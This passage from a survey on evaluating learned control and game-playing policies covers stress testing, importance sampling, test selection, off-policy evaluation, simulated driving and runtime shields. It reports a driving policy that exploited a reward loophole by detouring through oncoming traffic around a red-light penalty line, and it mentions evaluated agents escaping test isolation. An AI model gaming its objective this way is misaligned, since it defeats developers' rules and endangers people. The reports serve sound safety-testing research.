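They tried this on two simulated tasks. In the first, a car had to drive around a randomly shaped track without hitting a wall. In the second, a humanoid robot had to stay standing after starting in a random pose. The table shows the median effort needed to find one failure across five agents.

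| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 episodes (2.7 hours) | 5 episodes (1.1 minutes) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes (77 hours) | 33 episodes (6 minutes) |

The median saving was 198-fold in driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid, which reduced the savings in time to 27-fold and 61-fold. The humanoid had trained for just under 300,000 episodes, and random testing for that many episodes would still have had about a 7% chance of finding no failure.

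The researchers also tried the simpler method of replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often worked better than random testing. But one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those starts while still failing from others, as happened with the defended Go programs.

Guided search depends on the weaker versions failing in ways related to the finished policy's failures. If late training introduces a new kind of failure, an evaluator who follows the predictor will test the wrong conditions. The evaluator must also be able to set the conditions that lead to failure, which in a long game may be a sequence of moves by the opponent rather than the starting position.

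### The most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches over whole sequences of events. It trains an agent to control the policy's surroundings, such as other vehicles, the wind or errors in the sensors. Unlike an adversary trained only to win, this agent also pays a price for improbable events. In the version that Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe, its reward is

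- log p(x | s) for each event x that it causes in situation s, where p is the event's probability in ordinary conditions
- a fixed bonus if the episode ends in a failure
- minus the distance by which the system avoided failure, if it doesn't.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among sequences that end in failure, the most probable one gets the highest score. A crash that requires one event with a probability of 0.001 scores log 0.001 = −6.9, plus the bonus. A crash that requires three events with probabilities of 0.2 each scores log 0.008 = −4.8, plus the bonus. The agent will prefer the second crash, which is eight times as likely.

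Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found no failures in the same computing time.

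Some failures required a pilot to manoeuvre very aggressively at the worst moment. Others pointed to a design fault. The system coordinated aircraft in pairs, so when three were involved it could tell all of them to climb at the same rate. The development team already knew about this and was working on it.

The method can also compare an old system with a new one by running both in parallel and rewarding the search when only one fails. In 2,700 starting situations, Lee and colleagues found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. In separate large simulations, ACAS X had reduced the risk of a near-collision by 17% to 54%. A system that is safer overall can still fail where the old one would have worked, so a developer replacing one policy with another should look for such cases.

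According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), the most likely failure provides a bound because no other failure is more likely. This bound applies to the probability of each failure sequence, not to their total probability. If the most likely sequence has a probability of one in a billion, but 10 million others are each half as likely, the policy fails about 0.5% of the time. The search may also get stuck on a sequence that isn't the most likely one.

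The ranking depends on how accurately the simulator models everyone else. Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so some of the failures it found are even less likely in reality than in the simulator. For a policy that plays against people, a network trained to imitate human games could supply the probabilities. The search would then find the policy's mistakes that ordinary players might trigger by accident. It would probably rank the ring attack on KataGo as extremely unlikely, because people rarely played that way before researchers published it.

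*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of adaptive stress testing on a commercial self-driving truck system. Adaptive stress testing and a second method, based on a diffusion model, found failures where random testing had found none. The researchers then looked for patterns of sensor noise that the failures shared, because such patterns are more useful to engineers than a list of separate crashes.

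### From failures to a failure rate

Deliberately difficult tests produce too many failures, so an evaluator can't simply count them. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × C(x)

Here x is the starting condition of a test, p(x) is its probability in ordinary use, q(x) is its probability in the tests, and C(x) is 1 if the policy fails and 0 otherwise.

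Suppose 1% of tracks have a sharp bend, and a car crashes on 2% of those tracks and never on others. Its true crash rate is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02%, so random testing finds about one crash in 5,000 runs. If the evaluator instead gives half of the test tracks a sharp bend, each run on those tracks gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The car will crash about ten times in 1,000 runs, giving an estimated crash rate of 10 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.02%, which matches the true rate.

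Now suppose the car also crashes on 10% of tracks with a tunnel, which make up another 1% of tracks in ordinary use. The true crash rate is then 0.12%. The evaluator doesn't know about the tunnels, and the test distribution includes them only once in 100,000 runs. In 99% of tests with 1,000 runs, no tunnel appears, and the estimate stays near 0.02%, a sixth of the true rate. If one does appear and the car crashes, that crash has a weight of 1,000 and raises the estimate by 100 percentage points. The formula is right on average, but almost every test gives a badly wrong answer. If the test distribution leaves out tunnels, the formula is wrong on average too.

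Evaluators commonly guard against this by drawing some of the tests from ordinary conditions. If these make up 10% of the tests, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents the absurdly high estimate, but the evaluator would still see only about one tunnel in 1,000 runs and probably miss the problem. Importance sampling saves time on failures that the test distribution covers well, and random testing remains the main protection against the others.

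Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to choose the test distribution. They prove that the best choice is

q(x) ∝ p(x) × √f(x)

where f(x) is the true probability of failure from x. Compared with ordinary use, the evaluator should therefore increase the share of starts with a 25% failure rate five times as much as the share of starts with a 1% failure rate, rather than 25 times as much. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, this method needed 750 driving episodes, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. The researchers could check these results because they had also run millions of random episodes, which defeats the purpose in practice.

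Several papers from 2026 build on the same formula:

- *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) evaluates a robot policy that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes. Seeing 100 failures would take about 280,000 random episodes. When the method changes the conditions at every step, it multiplies the weights of all the steps, so a small mismatch at each step can produce a huge weight by the end.
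- *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates very low error rates in language models. It repeatedly moves the test distribution towards the errors found so far, which works because the errors turned out to be concentrated in certain kinds of problem. Uesato and colleagues had rejected this approach for the humanoid because its failures were too rare to provide a starting point.
- *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also estimates rare failures of language models. It warns that an estimate can collapse even though the tests produce more failures than before, if they miss a kind of failure that matters in ordinary use.
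- *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee for a limited number of tests, where many older guarantees hold only as the number of tests grows without limit.

Better estimates also help with choosing a policy. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. With random testing, 36 of them had no failures by the end of the evaluation, so the developer would have had to choose among them at random. The version chosen using importance sampling was more than three times as reliable. The last version wasn't necessarily the safest, because reliability went up and down during training.

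### Choosing a few tests from many

Developers may have hundreds of candidate policies to test against hundreds of opponents or conditions. Running every combination takes too long, especially if some tests involve people. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) introduced RPOSST, an algorithm that picks a few tests whose results closely match those of the full set.

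A small example from Sony AI's *RPOSST* (2023) has five policies and five tests, with results from −1 to 1. On the test that best separates the stronger policies from the weaker ones, each policy's score is within 0.6 of its average over all five tests. The error is larger for the hardest test, which only the best policy passes. Another policy scores −1 on that test but averages 0.4 over all five, an error of 1.4.

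RPOSST treats this choice as a two-player zero-sum game. One player chooses the tests and their weights, and the other looks for a policy that these tests misjudge. The second player can also change how much each test in the full set counts, since designers may later decide that, say, leaving the track matters more than they thought. Each round goes as follows:

1. The first player chooses a small number of tests and a weight for each.
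2. The program draws N pairs at random. Each pair consists of a policy that has already taken all the tests and one way of weighting the full set.
3. The second player keeps the k pairs for which the small test is most wrong.
4. The first player loses the average error over those k pairs and adjusts the weights by a form of regret matching, the rule behind CFR.

Suppose N is 4 and the errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With k at 4, the loss is the average of them all, 0.425, but with k at 2 it is the average of the worst two, 0.7. When k is small compared with N, the chosen test therefore does well even in unlucky cases. Morrill and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chosen test's loss is close to the lowest that any test of its size can achieve, and that the gap shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

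This guarantee covers future policies only if their results resemble mixtures of the results already given to the program. If a new training method produces policies with different strengths and weaknesses, the small test may misjudge them.

The researchers tried RPOSST on results from two computer poker competitions, one with 12 programs and one with 15, and on races in the video game Gran Turismo 7. They hid the results of some policies, chose the tests using the others, then checked the scores of the hidden policies. With two tests, RPOSST did about as well as, or better than, the best simpler method. Its clearest advantage was on the policies that were hardest to judge in the 2017 no-limit poker competition.

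In the racing game, the full set had 46 opponents, and RPOSST chose the same two in 90% of 100 repetitions. One of them won about half of its races. The other was weak and almost always lost to the best policies, but it separated the worst policies from the rest. Racing against these two identified the same three policies as racing against the full set, with 1/23 as many races. Sony's developers had faced this choice of policy when they released their racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, to the public.

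Every method had larger errors when the researchers scored a collision as −1, so a few tests gave more accurate predictions of who wins than of a score that includes collisions.

RPOSST also isn't designed to find rare failures, because it tries to match an average. A policy that beats 45 opponents every time and always loses to the 46th averages 98%. A small test that gives it 100% is off by only two percentage points, but it misses the one weakness an attacker would use. The full set of tests may miss weaknesses too. For example, a test chosen from poker competition matches wouldn't reveal the ones that local best response found. Developers could use RPOSST to shorten the list of candidates, then spend the time saved searching for failures in the finalists.

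### Evaluating a policy from recorded games

Sometimes there is no simulator, and trying an untested policy on real people would be too risky. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have done from records of an old one. Its simplest form is importance sampling over actions:

estimated pay-off = (1/n) × Σ over games of [Π π(a | I) / b(a | I)] × pay-off

Here π is the new policy, b is the old one, and the product runs over the player's actions a at information states I in that game. If the old policy bet 20% of the time and the new one would bet 60%, a recorded bet has a weight of 3. The formula leaves out the probabilities of the cards and of the opponents' actions because they are the same under both policies and cancel.

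The estimate gets worse quickly in long games. Ten decisions with a weight of 3 each multiply to give one game a weight of 59,049, so a few games can determine the whole result. Bongers, a researcher at CWI in the Netherlands, calls this the curse of horizon. If the old policy never took an action that the new one would take, the records contain no information about that action.

In a strategic game, the opponents' probabilities cancel only if the opponents don't respond to the change in policy. Suppose an opener in Kuhn's three-card poker always bets the high card, never bets the middle card and bluffs with the low card 1% of the time. Responders have learned to fold the middle card to any bet. In the records, a bluff wins 1 against the middle card and loses 2 against the high card, an average of −0.5. Passing with the low card loses 1, so off-policy evaluation favours always bluffing with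 it. Once the opener does this, responders with the middle card have a reason to call, and if they do, every bluff loses 2. The records were accurate, but they came from games against opponents who had adjusted to the old policy.

A developer who needs some protection against overestimates can calculate a lower bound. Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, divide the records into two parts. The policy learns from one part and the bound is calculated from the other, so the policy isn't tested on games it learned from. They use bootstrapping, which draws many new samples of games from the test records, allowing repeats, and recalculates the estimate for each sample. The 5th percentile of these estimates is an approximate 95% lower bound, and the developer can deploy the policy once this bound is high enough. The bound can't reflect a disaster that is missing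 from the test records, because every new sample is drawn from them.

Developers usually check the results more than once, collecting more games when the answer is unclear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value when the number of games is fixed in advance. With ten evenly spaced checks as the data grow, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%. A developer who stops at the first favourable result will therefore release bad policies more often than they would expect from a 5% error rate.

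A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The developer can therefore check the results after every game and stop at any time, but each interval is wider than an ordinary one. Bongers has derived confidence sequences for off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning and tested them on a small grid game, where ordinary intervals missed the true value at several sample sizes. His sequences are only approximately valid and need large samples, and he lists the full paper as work in progress. They also assume that the recorded conditions stay the same, so they don't account for opponents who change their play after the release.

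## From the simulator to use in the world

Developers can give a poker program every legal action, the number of opponents and the value of a win. A driving policy has to handle rules that people partly settle among themselves on the road, and a changing set of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Developers can also replay a lost poker hand many times, but they can't rerun a real crash to find out whether braking earlier would have prevented it.

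People also disagree about how to score driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard driving benchmarks contradict each other. The simulator CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. Another benchmark, nuPlan, ignores red lights, penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so running a red light can raise the score.

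### A racing agent released to players

Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony AI's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo 7, had the smallest gap between training and use, because it trained in the same game that people play. It had already raced world-class drivers in exhibitions. After its release, it also had to race players of every skill level around the world, who might drive timidly, aggressively or badly.

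Sophy's developers had hundreds of good policies and had to pick one. Sony AI explains that each combination of a corner and a kind of car ahead or behind is a potential test, so they couldn't run them all. RPOSST addresses this problem. The developers also restricted what they released in February 2023. Sophy was available for a limited time on four tracks, and players chose from a fixed selection of cars. According to the game's developer, Polyphony Digital, players faced four races of increasing difficulty, each against four Sophy cars of different performance levels.

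This trial showed the team how well the network worked inside the finished game and guided later engineering. Beating a champion doesn't show that an agent will be enjoyable for beginners to race. Sony AI reports that players wanted Sophy as a permanent feature but also looked forward to a version suited to all skill levels.

The range of cars and tracks then grew in steps. Polyphony Digital's *'Gran Turismo Sophy 2.0' Now Available in Gran Turismo 7!* describes a release that November with 340 cars on nine tracks. In March 2025, Sony AI (2025) added Sophy to the game's custom races, where players choose its cars. Each step created combinations that the earlier trial hadn't covered, but the worst a bad overtake in a video game can do is make someone lose a race.

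### Driving policies trained on each other

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained their driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow. One network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian on variations of eight artificial maps. Training covered over 1.6 billion km in under ten days on eight GPUs and used no human driving data.

To keep the policy from relying on one kind of partner, the researchers gave each road user its own random reward weights, hidden from the others. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against traffic. The simulator also added noise to the vehicles' positions and movements.

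In the researchers' best-known test, the policy shared the road with copies of itself, all set to put safety first, and the noise in the vehicles' movements was reduced. The policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or over 3 million km, between incidents. Because the other drivers were copies, this is a self-play score, like that of a Hanabi pair that trained together. For reference, the researchers note that people in the United States drive about 829,000 km per police-reported crash.

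Tests with other simulated drivers are more informative. In Waymax, which starts from recorded traffic, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged that the policy was at fault in five of these and could have avoided them. In the others, a simulated driver did something the policy could not avoid, such as swerving into its car, or the scene began with a collision already under way. The policy beat the best specialised programs on all three benchmarks the team used.

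Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that their open version matches these benchmark results with one GPU instead of eight. This makes it unlikely that the original results were a fluke, although the two teams weren't fully independent, since Eugene Vinitsky worked on both versions.

More training doesn't produce this robustness by itself. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies by self-play for up to 100 billion steps and tested them at intervals. Even early in training, a policy with a simple reward was almost never at fault in collisions with copies of itself. This didn't carry over to traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how drivers follow the car in front. According to the paper, Gigaflow's random reward weights closed much of this gap.

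Self-play can also produce "alien driving conventions", as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues call them in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). Their remedy, which resembles the one used for Diplomacy, is to add a penalty for departing from human driving, and it needs only 30 minutes of recordings. The resulting policies coordinated with human trajectories they hadn't trained on. This is an easier test than a live one, because a recorded driver can't react to the policy.

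### What the Tartu policy learned instead of the traffic code

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the remaining problems. The group wants to put such a policy in a real car in Tartu, Estonia, and trained on a precise map of the city with 436 km of lanes.

Their first agents took bends at impossible speeds because the simulator had no limit on grip. The researchers then added a limit, so that a car could hold a bend of radius r only up to a speed of √(μgr), where g is the acceleration of gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. They drew μ at random between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle and hid it from the policy. In a bend with a radius of 20 metres, the limit is between about 42 and 57 km/h, so the policy has to allow for the lower figure to stay on the road reliably. They also made each car respond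 up to 10% more or less strongly to steering and acceleration. Without this variation, the policy made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars handle differently.

Traffic rules were harder to get right. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. The policy learned to go around the line through the oncoming lane. This dangerous maneuver accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers reviewed in CARLA. In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which broke CARLA's rule but not the one used in training. The violation count includes both cases, and the researchers could tell them apart only by watching the recordings.

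The policy also ignored the lines that tell drivers to give way. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one. The cars had found a way to share the junction that didn't depend on priority, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

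The reward included nothing specific to pedestrians, so the policy was not specifically trained to respect them. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped in 39% of cases. When one was already walking across, it stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%.

Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policy still crashes and leaves the road too often for real use. It is about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less training, so some of these failures may disappear with scale. The red-light loophole may remain, because a better learner may find it sooner. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

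Their policy also receives the exact position of every nearby object, which no camera can provide. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses this by using a policy with exact positions to train a second policy that receives only simulated camera images, then adapting the second to real images. In April 2026, *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) still described the direct use of simulator-trained policies on full-size vehicles as very limited. It tested one on a full-size vehicle, but that policy hadn't learned by self-play. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the company trains its autonomous lorries by self-play to prepare them for dangerous encounters that a driver may not meet in years.

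### Air combat with a pilot on board

Learned policies for air combat have moved from simulation to full-size aircraft. In August 2020, a policy built by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The policy received the other aircraft's exact position and often fired head-on at close range. Training rules forbid human pilots to take such shots because the aircraft might collide, which is harmless in simulation.

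In December 2022, learned policies began to fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, first against simulated opponents. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023, the aircraft flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on encounters in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The X-62A had to stay within set flight limits, and safety pilots on board could switch the policy off. DARPA said in April 2024 that the safety pilots hadn't needed to do this during the dogfights, but it did not announce who won.

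The programme changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, so the flights were not 21 tests of one policy. Even if they had been, and no pilot had intervened, the 3/n bound would show only that interventions were needed in fewer than about one flight in seven. The safety pilots and flight limits justified the flights, and the record is too short to justify removing those safeguards.

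### Blocking actions that lead to a forbidden state

A safety pilot is one kind of runtime safeguard, a separate mechanism that checks or overrides a policy's actions while the policy is in use. A shield is an automatic safeguard that looks ahead from the current situation and blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state. The policy can still choose any other action.

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues tested whether trained agents play old video games safely. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games, such as "don't lose lives" or, in a game where a bird has to cross a road, "duck avoids cars". They then checked six trained agents against these properties by running each from every random starting condition the emulator could produce.

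All six agents violated 24 of the properties. The only properties that all six satisfied were four easy ones, which an agent acting at random satisfies more than half the time. Some agents satisfied properties that people find difficult, such as never dying, but walked out of bounds, which takes no planning to avoid. The agents had learned from the score alone, and an average score can stay high despite occasional lapses.

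The shield needs no retraining. Before each move, it does the following:

1. It copies the current state of the game and plays out every combination of moves for a fixed number of steps.
2. It labels each of these continuations safe or unsafe.
3. It keeps only the actions whose continuations are all safe.
4. From those, it takes the action that the agent rates highest.

If a car is about to pass in front of the duck, the shield blocks "up", and the agent must choose another action. With the shield, all six agents satisfied every property that needs little foresight. They also satisfied some difficult ones that they had previously satisfied in most but not all runs.

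The shield can't detect a crash that would happen after the last step it checks. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second in a lane it can't leave, and its brakes slow it by 4 metres per second every second, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 49 metres ahead, a crash is already unavoidable. But if the shield checks only two seconds ahead, every action seems safe, because even at full acceleration the car covers only 48 metres in that time. A longer look-ahead would have caught this earlier, but it requires checking more combinations of actions. With three actions per step, ten steps make 59,049 combinations, and each further step triples the number.

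The shield also relies on an exact copy of the game that it can save and restart. Nobody has such a copy of a street, so a shield for a car would have to predict what other people will do. A shield designed on the assumption that they will drive normally fails when they don't, while one that allows for anything they could physically do may block every action, because a nearby driver could always swerve.

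A shield also cannot enforce a rule that nobody has written down correctly. A shield that forbids crossing the red line in the Tartu simulator would let the car go around the line. Because a shield changes the policy's behaviour, evaluators have to test the two together. Pedestrians who learn that a shielded car always stops can step out whenever they like, which is safe for them but may leave the car stuck.

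### Frozen policies and policies that adapt

If a developer freezes a policy at release, the test results apply to the program that people will encounter. But opponents can study a frozen policy for as long as they like, and the attacks on KataGo all began with a frozen copy. A policy that keeps learning is harder to target because it changes, but after enough updates the original test results no longer apply to it.

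AlphaExploitem, the poker agent that remembers earlier hands against the same opponent, falls between the two because its network stays fixed while its behaviour changes with what it remembers. Murgoci and colleagues measured how much this matters by hiding the earlier hands from the trained agent. In Leduc poker, its winnings fell from 1.10 to 0.54 big blinds per hand against weak players it had trained against, and from 1.16 to 0.52 against unfamiliar weak players. About half of these winnings therefore came from behaviour that a test of single hands would miss.

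Memory also makes exhaustive testing much harder. In Kuhn's three-card poker, a player has only six information states in each seat. If cards stay hidden after a fold, a completed hand can look 24 different ways to that player. After ten hands there are 24¹⁰, or about 63 trillion, possible histories, and the agent could respond differently to each.

An opponent could exploit this by bluffing constantly for 50 low-stakes hands, then playing only strong cards once the agent has learned to call. Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how well their agent handles opponents who change how they play, although one weak player in their Kuhn tests did switch styles every 50 hands. An evaluator can at least repeat such a test exactly by clearing the agent's memory. If the agent's weights also change, the evaluator needs a saved copy of them from every stage.

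A practical compromise is to freeze each version, collect experience from its use, then train and test a successor before releasing it. This works only if testing keeps pace with the updates. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, note that the rules of a video game in production can change daily, while training a league like AlphaStar's took 44 days. Their faster attack on a frozen agent uses the agent's own value estimates. For each move, the attacker receives

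game reward − α × (the agent's best estimated value in the next position)

so it gets feedback long before the game ends. In tic-tac-toe and Connect 4, where the opponent was a search program, attackers trained this way improved faster than ones that received only the game reward.

This shortcut may miss the worst weaknesses. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost its ring of stones, so this formula would have penalised an attacker for every step towards that position. Bairamian and colleagues keep α small, partly because the agent's estimates can be wrong. A quick attack of this kind suits daily checks, with a slower search that doesn't use the agent's estimates run before each major release.

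### When the test itself is not sealed

Tests also rest on assumptions about the test environment. Suppose a company evaluates hundreds of language-model agents at once, assuming each is isolated from the others and from the outside world. If the agents can exchange messages and reach real computers, the company is unintentionally testing a large group of agents with real targets. The runs are also no longer independent, so statistical limits such as the 3/n bound no longer apply.

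### A release argument

A release argument states what the developer claims about a policy, the evidence for each claim, and the assumptions needed for the evidence to support it. For example, a company that wanted to release Gigaflow's policy on public roads might claim that it crashes no more often than human drivers. Nobody has proposed this, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about the physical world have to wait for work on transfer from simulation. But their results show what the argument would look like.

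| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| It rarely crashes in ordinary traffic | Over 3 million simulated km between incidents | Other road users drive like cautious copies of the policy |
| It copes with unfamiliar drivers | Five avoidable, at-fault collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes | Simulated drivers resemble people, and the developers judged fault correctly |
| It obeys traffic rules | Very few red-light violations in CARLA | The simulator's rules match the law, and the policy has found no loophole |
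| It perceives the road well enough | Good results on benchmarks built from real, imperfect sensor data | Errors in the car's own sensors are no worse |
| Something will catch its remaining mistakes | None | A driver or shield reacts in time |

The first row has by far the largest number, but it rests on the least believable assumption. The second row's assumption is better, but its scenes cover too little driving, since each is shorter than 100 metres and together they total less than 4,410 km. To show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than one crash per 829,000 km, a company would need about 2.5 million km without a crash. The scenes may be harder than ordinary driving, which makes them useful for finding faults, but their results can't simply be converted into a crash rate.

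The third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a similar reward in the Tartu study led to the detour around the red line. Sisask and colleagues were surprised that Gigaflow's policy hadn't taken a similar detour. Until somebody explains the difference, a company should test for the loophole directly in its own simulator. The last row is empty, which would be reason enough to refuse the release.

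A narrower claim would need less evidence. The company might claim only that the policy can drive one route in Tartu, in daylight, below 30 km/h, with a trained driver ready to take over. It could first run the policy in a car that a person is driving and compare the policy's decisions with the driver's, then let it drive on a closed track with people who don't know how it was trained. The main assumption would be that the driver notices mistakes in time, which the company could test by introducing mistakes on the track.

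In its argument, the company should also state what would end the release. If drivers take over more often than expected, or if people on the route start to behave differently around the car, an assumption has failed and the company should stop using the car until it has new evidence. It should do the same when it updates the policy, since it tested the old version.
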